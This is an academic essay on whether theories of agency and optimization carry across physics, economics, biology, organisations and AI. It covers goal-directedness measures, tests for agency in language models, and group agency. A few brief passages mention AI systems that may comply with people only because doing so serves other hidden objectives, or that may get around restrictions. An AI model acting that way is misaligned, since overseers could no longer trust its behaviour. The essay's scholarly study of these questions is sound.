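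Philosophers disagree about which part of this is explanatory. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a model as crude as Ising's can explain real fluids because physicists can show that the details it leaves out are irrelevant, not because it shares features with them. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this can't account for why the model helps to explain the fluid but not the reverse, since both belong to the same class. He also thinks the proposal risks becoming an appeal to common features, which here would be dimension and symmetry.

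Batterman replies that fluids and magnets do share these features, but that someone still has to explain why these are the ones that matter. Fluids and magnets share many others, such as being made of atoms, and a list of shared features doesn't show which ones are important. Lange's point about direction seems right to me as far as it goes, but Batterman's question is more useful for comparing companies with neural networks. Both adjust themselves to raise some measured quantity. To forecast one from the other, we would also need a reason to think that their differences, such as employees' ability to refuse an order, don't affect the result.

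### Systems in general

General systems theory had a much wider scope. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, dates its first announcement to 1945. The economist Kenneth Boulding (1956) set out a programme for it in *General Systems Theory*, suggesting a search for patterns that recur across the sciences. For example, animals, commodities, social classes and molecules all form populations, which gain and lose members and can compete with one another. Boulding also proposed ranking systems by complexity, from static frameworks through clockworks and thermostats up to living things and societies.

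Boulding hoped theorists would use the gaps in such a ranking to look for missing theories, as chemists had used the gaps in the periodic table to search for unknown elements. But Dmitri Mendeleev also predicted approximate weights and densities for the missing elements, which chemists could check against gallium when they found it in 1875. A gap in Boulding's ranking shows only that nobody has yet written a certain kind of theory. The population equations have a similar limitation, since a researcher who knows the birth and death rates of fish still has to measure the rates for commodities.

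Boulding himself warned that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". The same year, the philosopher Roger Buck argued that a concept covering everything is empty, and he could think of nothing that would not count as a system. One systems theorist had compared slime moulds gathering when food runs out with Londoners during the Blitz, and Buck asked whether we should conclude that Londoners are a kind of slime mould. He also imagined two scientists finding the same formula, one for frost building up in a refrigerator and the other for carbon in a car engine, and asked what anyone would learn from a systems theorist pointing out the match.

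Von Bertalanffy answered that science is full of shared formulas, such as the law of gravitation, which covers falling apples, planets and tides. The example undermines his answer, because physicists can measure the gravitational constant with lead balls in a laboratory and then use it for the planets. The frost and the carbon share no such constant. *What is a general system principle*, a page on a psychology website, credits the systems theorist Anatol Rapoport with a better answer, that some similarities are deep. Its example is variation followed by selection, which appears in both evolution and creative thought. That pattern may well be useful to look for, but it doesn't let anyone use a biologist's measurements to predict how quickly a composer will improve.

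### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory began with a real theorem. In a book of 1972, the French mathematician René Thom considered systems that settle at a low point in a smooth landscape while outside conditions slowly reshape it. With no more than four such conditions, sudden jumps typically take one of seven basic forms. In the best known, the cusp, the system comes to rest where

$$x^3 - bx - a = 0$$

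If $b$ is large enough, the system has two stable resting points, and a small change in $a$ can make it jump from one to the other. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman used the cusp to model a dog that is both angry and frightened and may switch abruptly from attack to flight. He and others also applied it to stock market crashes and prison riots.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* in 1977 that these applications relied on quantities nobody knew how to measure, such as rage, and on unjustified assumptions, and that their predictions were often vague or wrong. The mathematics makes the measurement problem worse, because Thom's result holds however one smoothly stretches the axes. By itself, it therefore gives neither the level of anger at which the dog will attack nor the size of the jump.

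Defenders, including Zeeman, replied that the critics had treated exploratory models as finished ones and neglected the theory's successes in physics. The economist J. Barkley Rosser later argued that his own field had overreacted and thrown out useful methods along with the bad applications. The physics supports part of this defence. Michael Berry used the theory to study the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. Light follows paths of stationary travel time, so optics supplies the landscape that Zeeman had to assume for the dog. The theory then predicts that, as the wavelength shrinks, brightness grows as the wavelength to the power $-1/3$ at a simple edge and $-1/2$ at a cusp.

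The cusp does less well on fluids. With $a = 0$ and $b$ positive, the stable solutions of the cusp equation are $x = \pm\sqrt{b}$. If $b$ measures the distance below the critical temperature, the exponent is 1/2, the mean-field value that experiments ruled out. The cusp correctly shows two states merging into one, but it leaves out the fluctuations that determine the exponent.

### An equation that cannot be wrong

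The American scientist George Price published an equation for evolutionary change in 1970, and he believed that it described selection of every kind, well beyond genetics. Suppose a population has $n$ members. Member $i$ has a trait $z_i$, such as height, and leaves $w_i$ offspring, whose average trait is $z_i + \delta_i$. If $\bar w$ is the average number of offspring, the average trait changes by

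$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{n\bar w}\sum_i w_i(z_i+\delta_i) - \bar z$$

Multiplying by $\bar w$ and separating the terms gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i z_i - \bar w\,\bar z\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\delta_i$$

The bracket is the definition of a covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The last term is an average, so

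$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\delta)$$

The derivation uses only definitions and arithmetic, so the equation would hold for firms that open branches or AI models that developers copy and modify, whatever happened to them. Suppose one shop charges £1 for coffee and opens one branch, while another charges £3 and opens three, and the branches copy their parents' prices. If only the branches count as the next generation, the average price rises from £2 to £2.50, and the covariance term accounts for all of the rise. If the expensive shop had opened no branches, the average would have fallen to £1, and the covariance term would have accounted for all of that fall too.

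The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued since 2005 that biologists often overlook this. He says they write down the equation, interpret its terms and appear to have derived a result, although any prediction has to come from a model of who reproduces and why. Andy Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, accepted in 2020 that prediction is not the equation's main use. He defended it as a general theory of selection that separates the effect of selection from that of imperfect inheritance and helps biologists see how different accounts of social behaviour are related.

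The two positions differ less than they seem to. An identity can be an excellent way to organise a problem, and a researcher who forgets the second term may make a serious mistake. But predictions require further assumptions. Animal breeders, for example, assume that offspring inherit a stable fraction of their parents' advantage. If that fraction is 0.3 and the chosen parents exceed the herd's average by ten units, the offspring should exceed it by three. This forecast can turn out to be wrong, and the fraction would have to be measured separately for coffee shops.

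### Crime, marriage and cigarettes

Rational-choice economics has a better record in new domains. From the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained behaviour outside markets as people making the best of their circumstances, which is close to what Mäki called derivational unification. Becker also tried to avoid explaining changes in behaviour by changes in taste. This serves the same purpose as Kitcher's stringency requirement, because it stops the economist from choosing a goal after seeing the action.

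Becker's theory of crime predicts that people offend less when they are more likely to be caught. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in 2004 with records from Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre there in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions across the city, for reasons unrelated to car theft. Car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no clear change one or two blocks away. The prediction held, but the theory had not predicted how large the fall would be.

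A prediction about marriage did less well. If spouses can bargain freely, they should divorce only when they would jointly be better off apart, because otherwise the one who wants to stay can offer the other a better deal. Letting either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent should therefore leave the divorce rate unchanged. Justin Wolfers found in 2006 that the divorce rate rose in American states after they made this change, although the rise faded within about a decade. An economist can plausibly repair the theory by adding that bargaining is difficult, but unless somebody measures that difficulty separately, the repaired theory would also have fitted a different result.

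Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the approach to addiction in 1988. Their theory predicts that forward-looking smokers will cut down now if they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, and Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman later found that pattern in American cigarette sales. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard statistical test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be addictive. The cigarette result might still be correct, but passing this test is weak evidence for a theory of addiction.

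### What the physics had that the others lacked

A physicist can work out the dimension and symmetry of a new material, look up the value of $\beta$ for that class, and run a laboratory test that could show that the value is wrong. None of the doubtful cases offers quite this kind of test. Becker's theory comes closest because it predicted the direction of an effect, but economists had to estimate the size separately in each field. Catastrophe theory gives exact numbers in optics, where other physics has already established the landscape, but not where its users only guess that a landscape exists. The Price equation applies to every population, and general systems theory applies to nearly everything.

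The renormalization group also gave physicists a reason to expect results from one system to carry over to another, and an idea of where this would stop. Economists have not shown in a comparable way that the differences between a burglar and a spouse stop mattering. Even in physics, universality covers only a few quantities close to a critical point, and it does not give the temperature of water's critical point. A common theory of alignment might have to be just as narrow, perhaps covering only how fast one kind of proxy worsens under heavy pressure.

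Some AI researchers want to revive the broader programme. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) cite Boulding and von Bertalanffy and argue that developers pay too much attention to single models and too little to how models interact with tools, people and one another. They avoid part of Buck's objection by defining agency so that some things lack it. Under their definition, a system has agency only if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks agency because it doesn't meet the last two conditions.

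Miehling and colleagues expect groups of fairly simple agents to develop abilities that the members lack. Causal reasoning might emerge as agents act on their surroundings and reduce their prediction errors, an idea that comes partly from the free-energy principle in neuroscience. Agents might also become aware of their own mistakes as they share how confident they are. Miehling and colleagues call these paths viable but not automatic, and give no figure for how many agents or how much communication they would require. If an experiment didn't produce these abilities, someone could therefore always say that the conditions weren't right.

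Their claim about delegation is more testable. They expect that when one agent sets a subgoal for another, which sets one for a third, the human's original instruction will constrain each new subgoal less. Researchers could vary the length of the chain and measure how far the subgoals drift. To make this a prediction of a general systems theory rather than an observation about AI agents, researchers could first estimate the rate of drift in human organisations, then check whether AI agents drift at the same rate.

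## Can anything fail to count as an agent or an optimizer?

Miehling and colleagues excluded the thermostat by adding conditions to the definition of "agent". Without such conditions the word fits everything, so anyone who applies it to companies, states and neural networks needs a test that some systems fail.

AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions that two leading companies use. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which might cover a payroll program that runs the same script every month. Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own steps and tool use, which excludes the payroll program but also every company and state.

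### A goal that fits everything

Economists and AI researchers usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A maximizer takes an action with the highest expected number. Suppose the function gives every outcome the same number, say 5. Every action then has an expected number of 5, so every possible behaviour maximizes the function.

Spreading the behaviour over time makes no difference. If a system gets a reward $c$ at every step, and a reward one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

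$$Q(s,a) = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, because it is the same for all actions and so every choice is optimal.

Requiring that the system care about something hardly helps, because a function that gives 1 to whatever the system actually did and 0 to everything else makes that behaviour the only optimal one. We can say that a rock wanted to be at the bottom of a hill if it rolled there, or on a ledge if it caught on one. We can also say that a working thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, that one with a jammed switch wants the heating on all night, and that a bankrupt firm was trying to go bankrupt. These descriptions are vacuous because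 we could have given one whatever happened.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They instead assume that the system takes better actions more often, rather than always taking the best one. An observer can then recover the reward, up to an added constant, by watching the system pursue it in two sufficiently different environments.

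The observer also has to assume something about competence. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases, because some absurd combinations of goal and skill are about as simple as the sensible one.

### Bottle caps and satellites

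"Optimizer" has a similar problem. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap is far better at keeping water in a bottle than a random piece of plastic, yet nobody would call it an optimizer. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a stricter definition, under which an optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't put spilled water back. A satellite doesn't either, because a knock leaves it in a new orbit.

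Flint's definition rules some things out, but a ball in a bowl meets it, because the ball rolls to the bottom from any side. If a ministry and a training procedure both meet the definition, we learn that each recovers from some disturbances, as the ball does. The systems that meet it have little else in common.

### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we call something an agent when doing so helps us predict it. To take the intentional stance is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to take the physical stance is to predict it from physics. A system fails Dennett's test if treating it as having goals doesn't improve the prediction. For example, we can predict a thrown stone's parabolic path from Newton's laws, and adding that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve that prediction.

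Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is below 20 degrees" and "keep it near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its millions of numbers. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent models give to the observed behaviour and $M_d$ the probability that the device models give it, and both kinds start out equally likely, then

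$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models had four possible goals, one per balloon, and allowed for some mistakes. The device models chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in the next square.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
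|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

These results are informative because the circling triangle could have moved differently and counted as an agent. The random triangle counts as a device only because the calculation has no third category besides agent and device.

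The choice of models matters even more in another trial, where the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If each agent model had to keep a single goal, the evidence favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent models change goals partway, it favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one. This flexibility didn't give the agent models an unfair advantage, because a model that allows many sequences of goals has to spread its probability among them and so gives less to each. The researchers had also fixed the four possible goals beforehand, whereas people who explain a company's changes of course often pick its goals afterwards.

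### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A firm counts, because it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe looks like a well-designed plug, but it doesn't count, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. The paper uses the rock to argue that we can't recognise an agent from its actual behaviour alone.

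Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice, whereas a mouse that runs right out of habit will carry on and fail the test. Before the change, the two mice behaved identically.

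The thermostat's result depends on what we count as part of it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems the same way. A training process usually counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy usually doesn't because it no longer changes.

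This complicates comparisons between companies and AI. A company contains the people who revise its methods, so it resembles the training process more than the finished model. But the distinction is less clear for language models. If a model reads that a command which used to save files now deletes them, and it stops using that command, it has adapted without retraining. Developers could already run this test on a particular model, and they would learn more from it than from arguing about whether neural networks in general are agents.

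### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead. They ask how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some utility function $U$, with whatever level of skill fits best:

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

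Here $n$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model chooser that takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The formula covers one decision. For several decisions, the terms are summed.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting chooser also does so 80% of the time, and the score is

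$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative.

Every system scores zero on this measure if the utility function is constant, because the model chooser then picks at random whatever $\beta$ is and predicts no better than chance. A system also scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. But a function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it did is still a problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if we measure its goal-directedness towards its own actions. They avoid this by specifying which outcomes the goal may concern, and they think it would be uninformative to ask how goal-directed a language model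 is towards the text it writes.

Easy goals produce low scores. When researchers widened the target from one square to four in a small simulated world with a cliff, the best policy's score fell because many other policies would now have reached the target too. Similarly, ending the year with some revenue is little evidence that a company was pursuing revenue. To calculate a score, though, researchers have to know what would have happened under other policies. They can learn this for a mouse in a simulation, but they can't rerun an economy to see how a bank would have done with different loans.

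A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17. A model that could measure perfectly but built towers averaging 16.5 centimetres would score $1.5/2$, or 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's actual measuring ability by asking it for the height of a single block.

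The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs of each task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger job, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

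These models are old now, but they ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. That is some evidence that the label is useful, because scores on one task partly predict scores on the others. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, however, and Everitt and colleagues say they would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings. A low score may also mean that a model was pursuing something else, such as the short answers its developers trained it to give. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with other objectives may do what people ask because that serves those objectives. A score near 1 would therefore not show which goal the system had.

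### Choices that no maximizer would make

Economists have worked on this problem the longest and have the best-developed test. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2, the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices swap, the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the shopper spends the full £10, although the other basket would have cost only £8.

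If more food is always better, no utility function fits these choices. On the first visit the shopper could have bought the second basket and had £2 left for more food, so the first basket must be better than the second. The same reasoning applies to the second visit, so the second basket must also be better than the first. Longer loops, in which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, are contradictions too. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of such choices avoids these contradictions exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced the choices.

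The test depends on the assumption that more is better. A shopper who didn't care about food at all could buy anything and still be maximizing a constant utility function. Choices can fail the test only because economists rule out such indifference in advance.

Economists also measure how severe the contradictions are by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them. The shopper above scores 0.8 out of 1, because on each visit the other basket would have cost 80% of what the shopper spent.

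Economists test whether a business maximises profit by checking whether it could have earned more, at one year's prices, by repeating what it did in another year. If a bakery would have made more money this year with last year's mix of flour, labour and loaves, and nothing stopped it from using that mix again, it wasn't maximising profit. A business can fail this test even if its owners care only about profit, because they may have made a mistake.

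Researchers can ask a language model the same budget questions, but they should use several wordings, because its answers might be consistent in one wording and contradictory in another. A high score in one wording would be a poor reason to expect consistency when the model is running a business.

Passing the test is weak evidence if nearly any behaviour would pass. With the shopper's two budgets, the choices contradict each other only if the first basket comes from the bread-heavy third of the first budget line and the second from the apple-heavy third of the second line. Someone choosing at random along both lines would do this one time in nine, so about 89% of possible behaviour passes. If the shopper's income had risen while prices stayed fixed, the lines would never cross and everyone would pass.

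The economist Reinhard Selten suggested correcting a theory's fit by taking the share of the data it fits and subtracting the share of possible data it allows. A theory that fits 95% of shoppers but allows 90% of possible behaviour scores $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$ and is nearly worthless. One that fits 80% but allows 10% scores $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$ and is informative. The constant utility function fits everything and allows everything, so it scores zero.

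Even if every real shopper passed the test with the two food budgets above, the theory would score only $1 - 0.89 = 0.11$. A claim that some ministry behaves like a rational agent needs the same correction, which means working out what share of the budgets the ministry could have written would also have counted as rational.

### Is agency only a point of view?

Each of these tests relied on a choice by the person running it, such as which outcomes count as goals or whether the thermostat includes its designers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference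 frame.

Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what the person is doing. Some researchers draw such boundaries statistically, using what they call a Markov blanket. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that leaving out a system's real goal can make a cause of that goal look like the goal itself. If we model a social media company without including revenue, time spent on the site may seem to be what it ultimately wants. Abel and colleagues' argument about goals relies on the zero reward function, which fits any behavior unless we add a principle that excludes it. A system with a fixed rule of turning left at red and right at green counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

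Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measure like MacDermott and colleagues' captures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They ask whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or just something yellow. They also put a second mouse in the grid. If both want the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, as is routine for competing firms, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

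Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to be written in one recognisable place, but it is weak evidence that goals can't be found, since a better method might succeed.

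Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective. They propose a requirement based on how a system processes information. Some systems only react, some have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only the last kind could be agents, so ordinary thermostats fail. But applying the requirement still depends on the frame we choose. A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, while the text it has read changes how it responds. Whether it changes its own rules depends on whether we count that text as part of the system.

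Abel and colleagues therefore seem right that the choices are unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that the label is meaningless. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going 100 is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Similarly, once Kenton and colleagues have said what counts as the mouse and what counts as the ice, whether the mouse changes direction is a question of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

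Physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of an agency frame to future work. So two people who draw the boundary around a company differently can't yet convert one's result into the other's. They can only agree on a purpose and choose the boundary that suits it. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a deployed model will get around a new restriction this week should test the model as it stands. One who is worried about next year's version should include the training process and the people who adjust it.

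The label becomes vacuous when someone chooses the frame after seeing the behaviour, as happened with the rock on the ledge. A cross-domain framework can also go wrong by using a different frame in each domain. If the test of a company includes its board and managers, the test of a neural network should include its developers and training process. If the test covers only the finished model, the company's pricing software is a better comparison than the company itself. This leaves open whether the people in a company form a single agent at all.

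## When is a group of agents itself an agent?

Companies and states consist of people who have their own goals and often disagree, yet we say that a company wants to enter a market or that a state fears its neighbour. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such statements are literally true. For a cross-domain framework, it matters more whether they help us predict anything better than we could by thinking about the members, or without mentioning goals at all.

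### The company's chart

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because it has an internal decision structure, meaning an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. Suppose an engineer recommends a new factory, an accountant estimates its cost, and seven of ten directors vote for it. The chart and the rules turn these separate acts into the company's decision to build, although no one person made it.

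*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) presents this argument alongside an objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez says that a company's actions always begin with its members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind to hold them.

French's chart helps a court decide whose acts count as the company's. It is less useful for predicting what a company will do, because a company with the same chart and rules could just as well have voted against the factory.

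### Three judges who contradict themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit have a stronger argument, which starts from a problem with voting. In an example from their 2002 paper *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
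|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable.

A different voting rule won't solve this if it only counts supporters and counts them the same way for every statement. Three statements in the table have exactly two supporters each: that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that these two things are not both true. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court also contradicts itself, because rejecting the third statement means holding that the contract was both valid and broken, and the court has already rejected the claim that it was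 valid.

List and Pettit prove that the same problem can arise in a group of any size. Groups can avoid it by giving something up. They can let one person decide or require a large enough majority, which for three questions means more than two thirds. With that rule, the three judges would have to be unanimous, and in this case they would decide nothing. Groups can also vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

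In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they can bear the loss. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. If they vote on the claims separately, each claim passes and the group buys the guard.

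List and Pettit later concluded that such a group forms its own judgments, and that we can't explain what it does from its members' attitudes alone. The examples show that a forecaster has to know the procedure as well as the members' opinions, but they give less support to the idea that the group pursues goals. A spreadsheet that combined the judges' votes by the same rule would reach the same consistent verdict, and we wouldn't say it had goals.

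### Members who vote for the result they want

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it gives the group a mind. The members know the procedure, so they can vote against their real views to get the outcome they want. Suppose judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't break it. If the court votes only on the premises and everyone votes honestly, it will find the defendant liable, which judge 1 thinks is wrong. Judge 1 can free the defendant by voting that the contract was invalid. Whoever sets the agenda can also free the defendant, by having the court vote only on liability.

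A group can even reject something that all its members know to be true. Suppose all three judges know that the contract was valid, but two of them want the defendant to go free and aren't sure how the others will vote. Both might vote that the contract was invalid, to be safe. We can easily explain the ruling by the two judges' goal and their uncertainty about the other votes, but we would have trouble explaining it if we treated the court as a single agent that forms beliefs from evidence.

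List and Pettit compare a group's members to neurons, since we don't explain what a person does by describing each neuron. Moen replies that neurons, unlike group members, don't act strategically to get the result they prefer. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also argues that voting paradoxes don't establish that there are irreducible group agents. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* makes a case like Moen's about legislatures and political parties.

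Moen's alternative also has a weakness, because he infers what the members cared about from how they voted. He writes that we can see the outcome, "whichever way it goes", as the work of whoever set the agenda. Inferring goals from results in this way would also let us say that a bankrupt firm was trying to go bankrupt. To predict the verdict from the judges' goals, we would need to know beforehand which questions each judge cares about most.

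Moen allows that group agency can be a useful fiction. For example, scholars of international relations predict a country's defence spending from its "beliefs" about a rival's spending. But the philosophical dispute doesn't settle when this fiction will lead to correct predictions.

### When one goal can stand in for many

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if a model with a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if somebody changed its circumstances.

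The analysis begins with a causal game, a diagram of what each party decides, what chance determines and what each party cares about, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for a decision is a policy, such as "charge £3 on weekdays". The mechanism for the number of customers might be the odds of a busy day at each price. Researchers can alter one mechanism and see whether the others change in response.

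Next comes a rationality condition. Let $c$ stand for all the other mechanisms, let $\pi(c)$ be the policy that some part of the model adopts in those circumstances, and let $U$ be a utility function. That part is an agent with goal $U$ if

$$\pi(c) \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi', c\right] \quad \text{for every } c$$

Its policy must score at least as high on $U$ as any other policy, whatever the circumstances. Game theorists call such a policy a best response.

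A constant $U$ would again let everything count as an agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes a rock but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a shop raises its prices whenever the shop next door repaints its sign. Its policy changes with the circumstances and a constant $U$ still fits it, so it counts as a non-trivial agent, even though its goal explains nothing about its behavior.

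The last requirement is causal abstraction, which holds when a simple model gives the same answers as a detailed one, including about interventions. Let $M(y)$ be what happens in the detailed model after an intervention $y$, such as a tax on certain citizens. Let $\tau$ summarise that outcome in the simple model's terms, and let $\omega$ translate the intervention into those terms. The simple model $M^*$ is an abstraction of the detailed one if

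$$\tau\big(M(y)\big) = M^*\big(\omega(y)\big)$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the members and then summarise, or summarise first and then intervene on the group.

A group can fail this requirement even if its members want exactly the same thing. Suppose two departments care only about their firm's output, and each must choose between an old computer system and a new one. Output is 1 if both choose the old system, 2 if both choose the new one and 0 if they differ. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new system. But if both departments have the old one, neither can raise output by switching alone, so they may keep it. The single-agent model leaves out this possibility and so isn't a valid abstraction. It would be valid if each department assumed the other would match its choice, because both would then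 pick the new system.

This approach makes the disagreement between Moen and the defenders of group agents matter less. If the abstraction holds, explanations based on the members and on the group give the same forecasts, so people can use whichever is easier; otherwise, they should look at the members.

### What the theorem rules out

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: none of its members ever changes its policy in response to the other mechanisms, the simple model keeps every detail of what the members can observe when they act, and every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. Under these conditions, a group doesn't gain the ability to revise its policy when none of its members has it.

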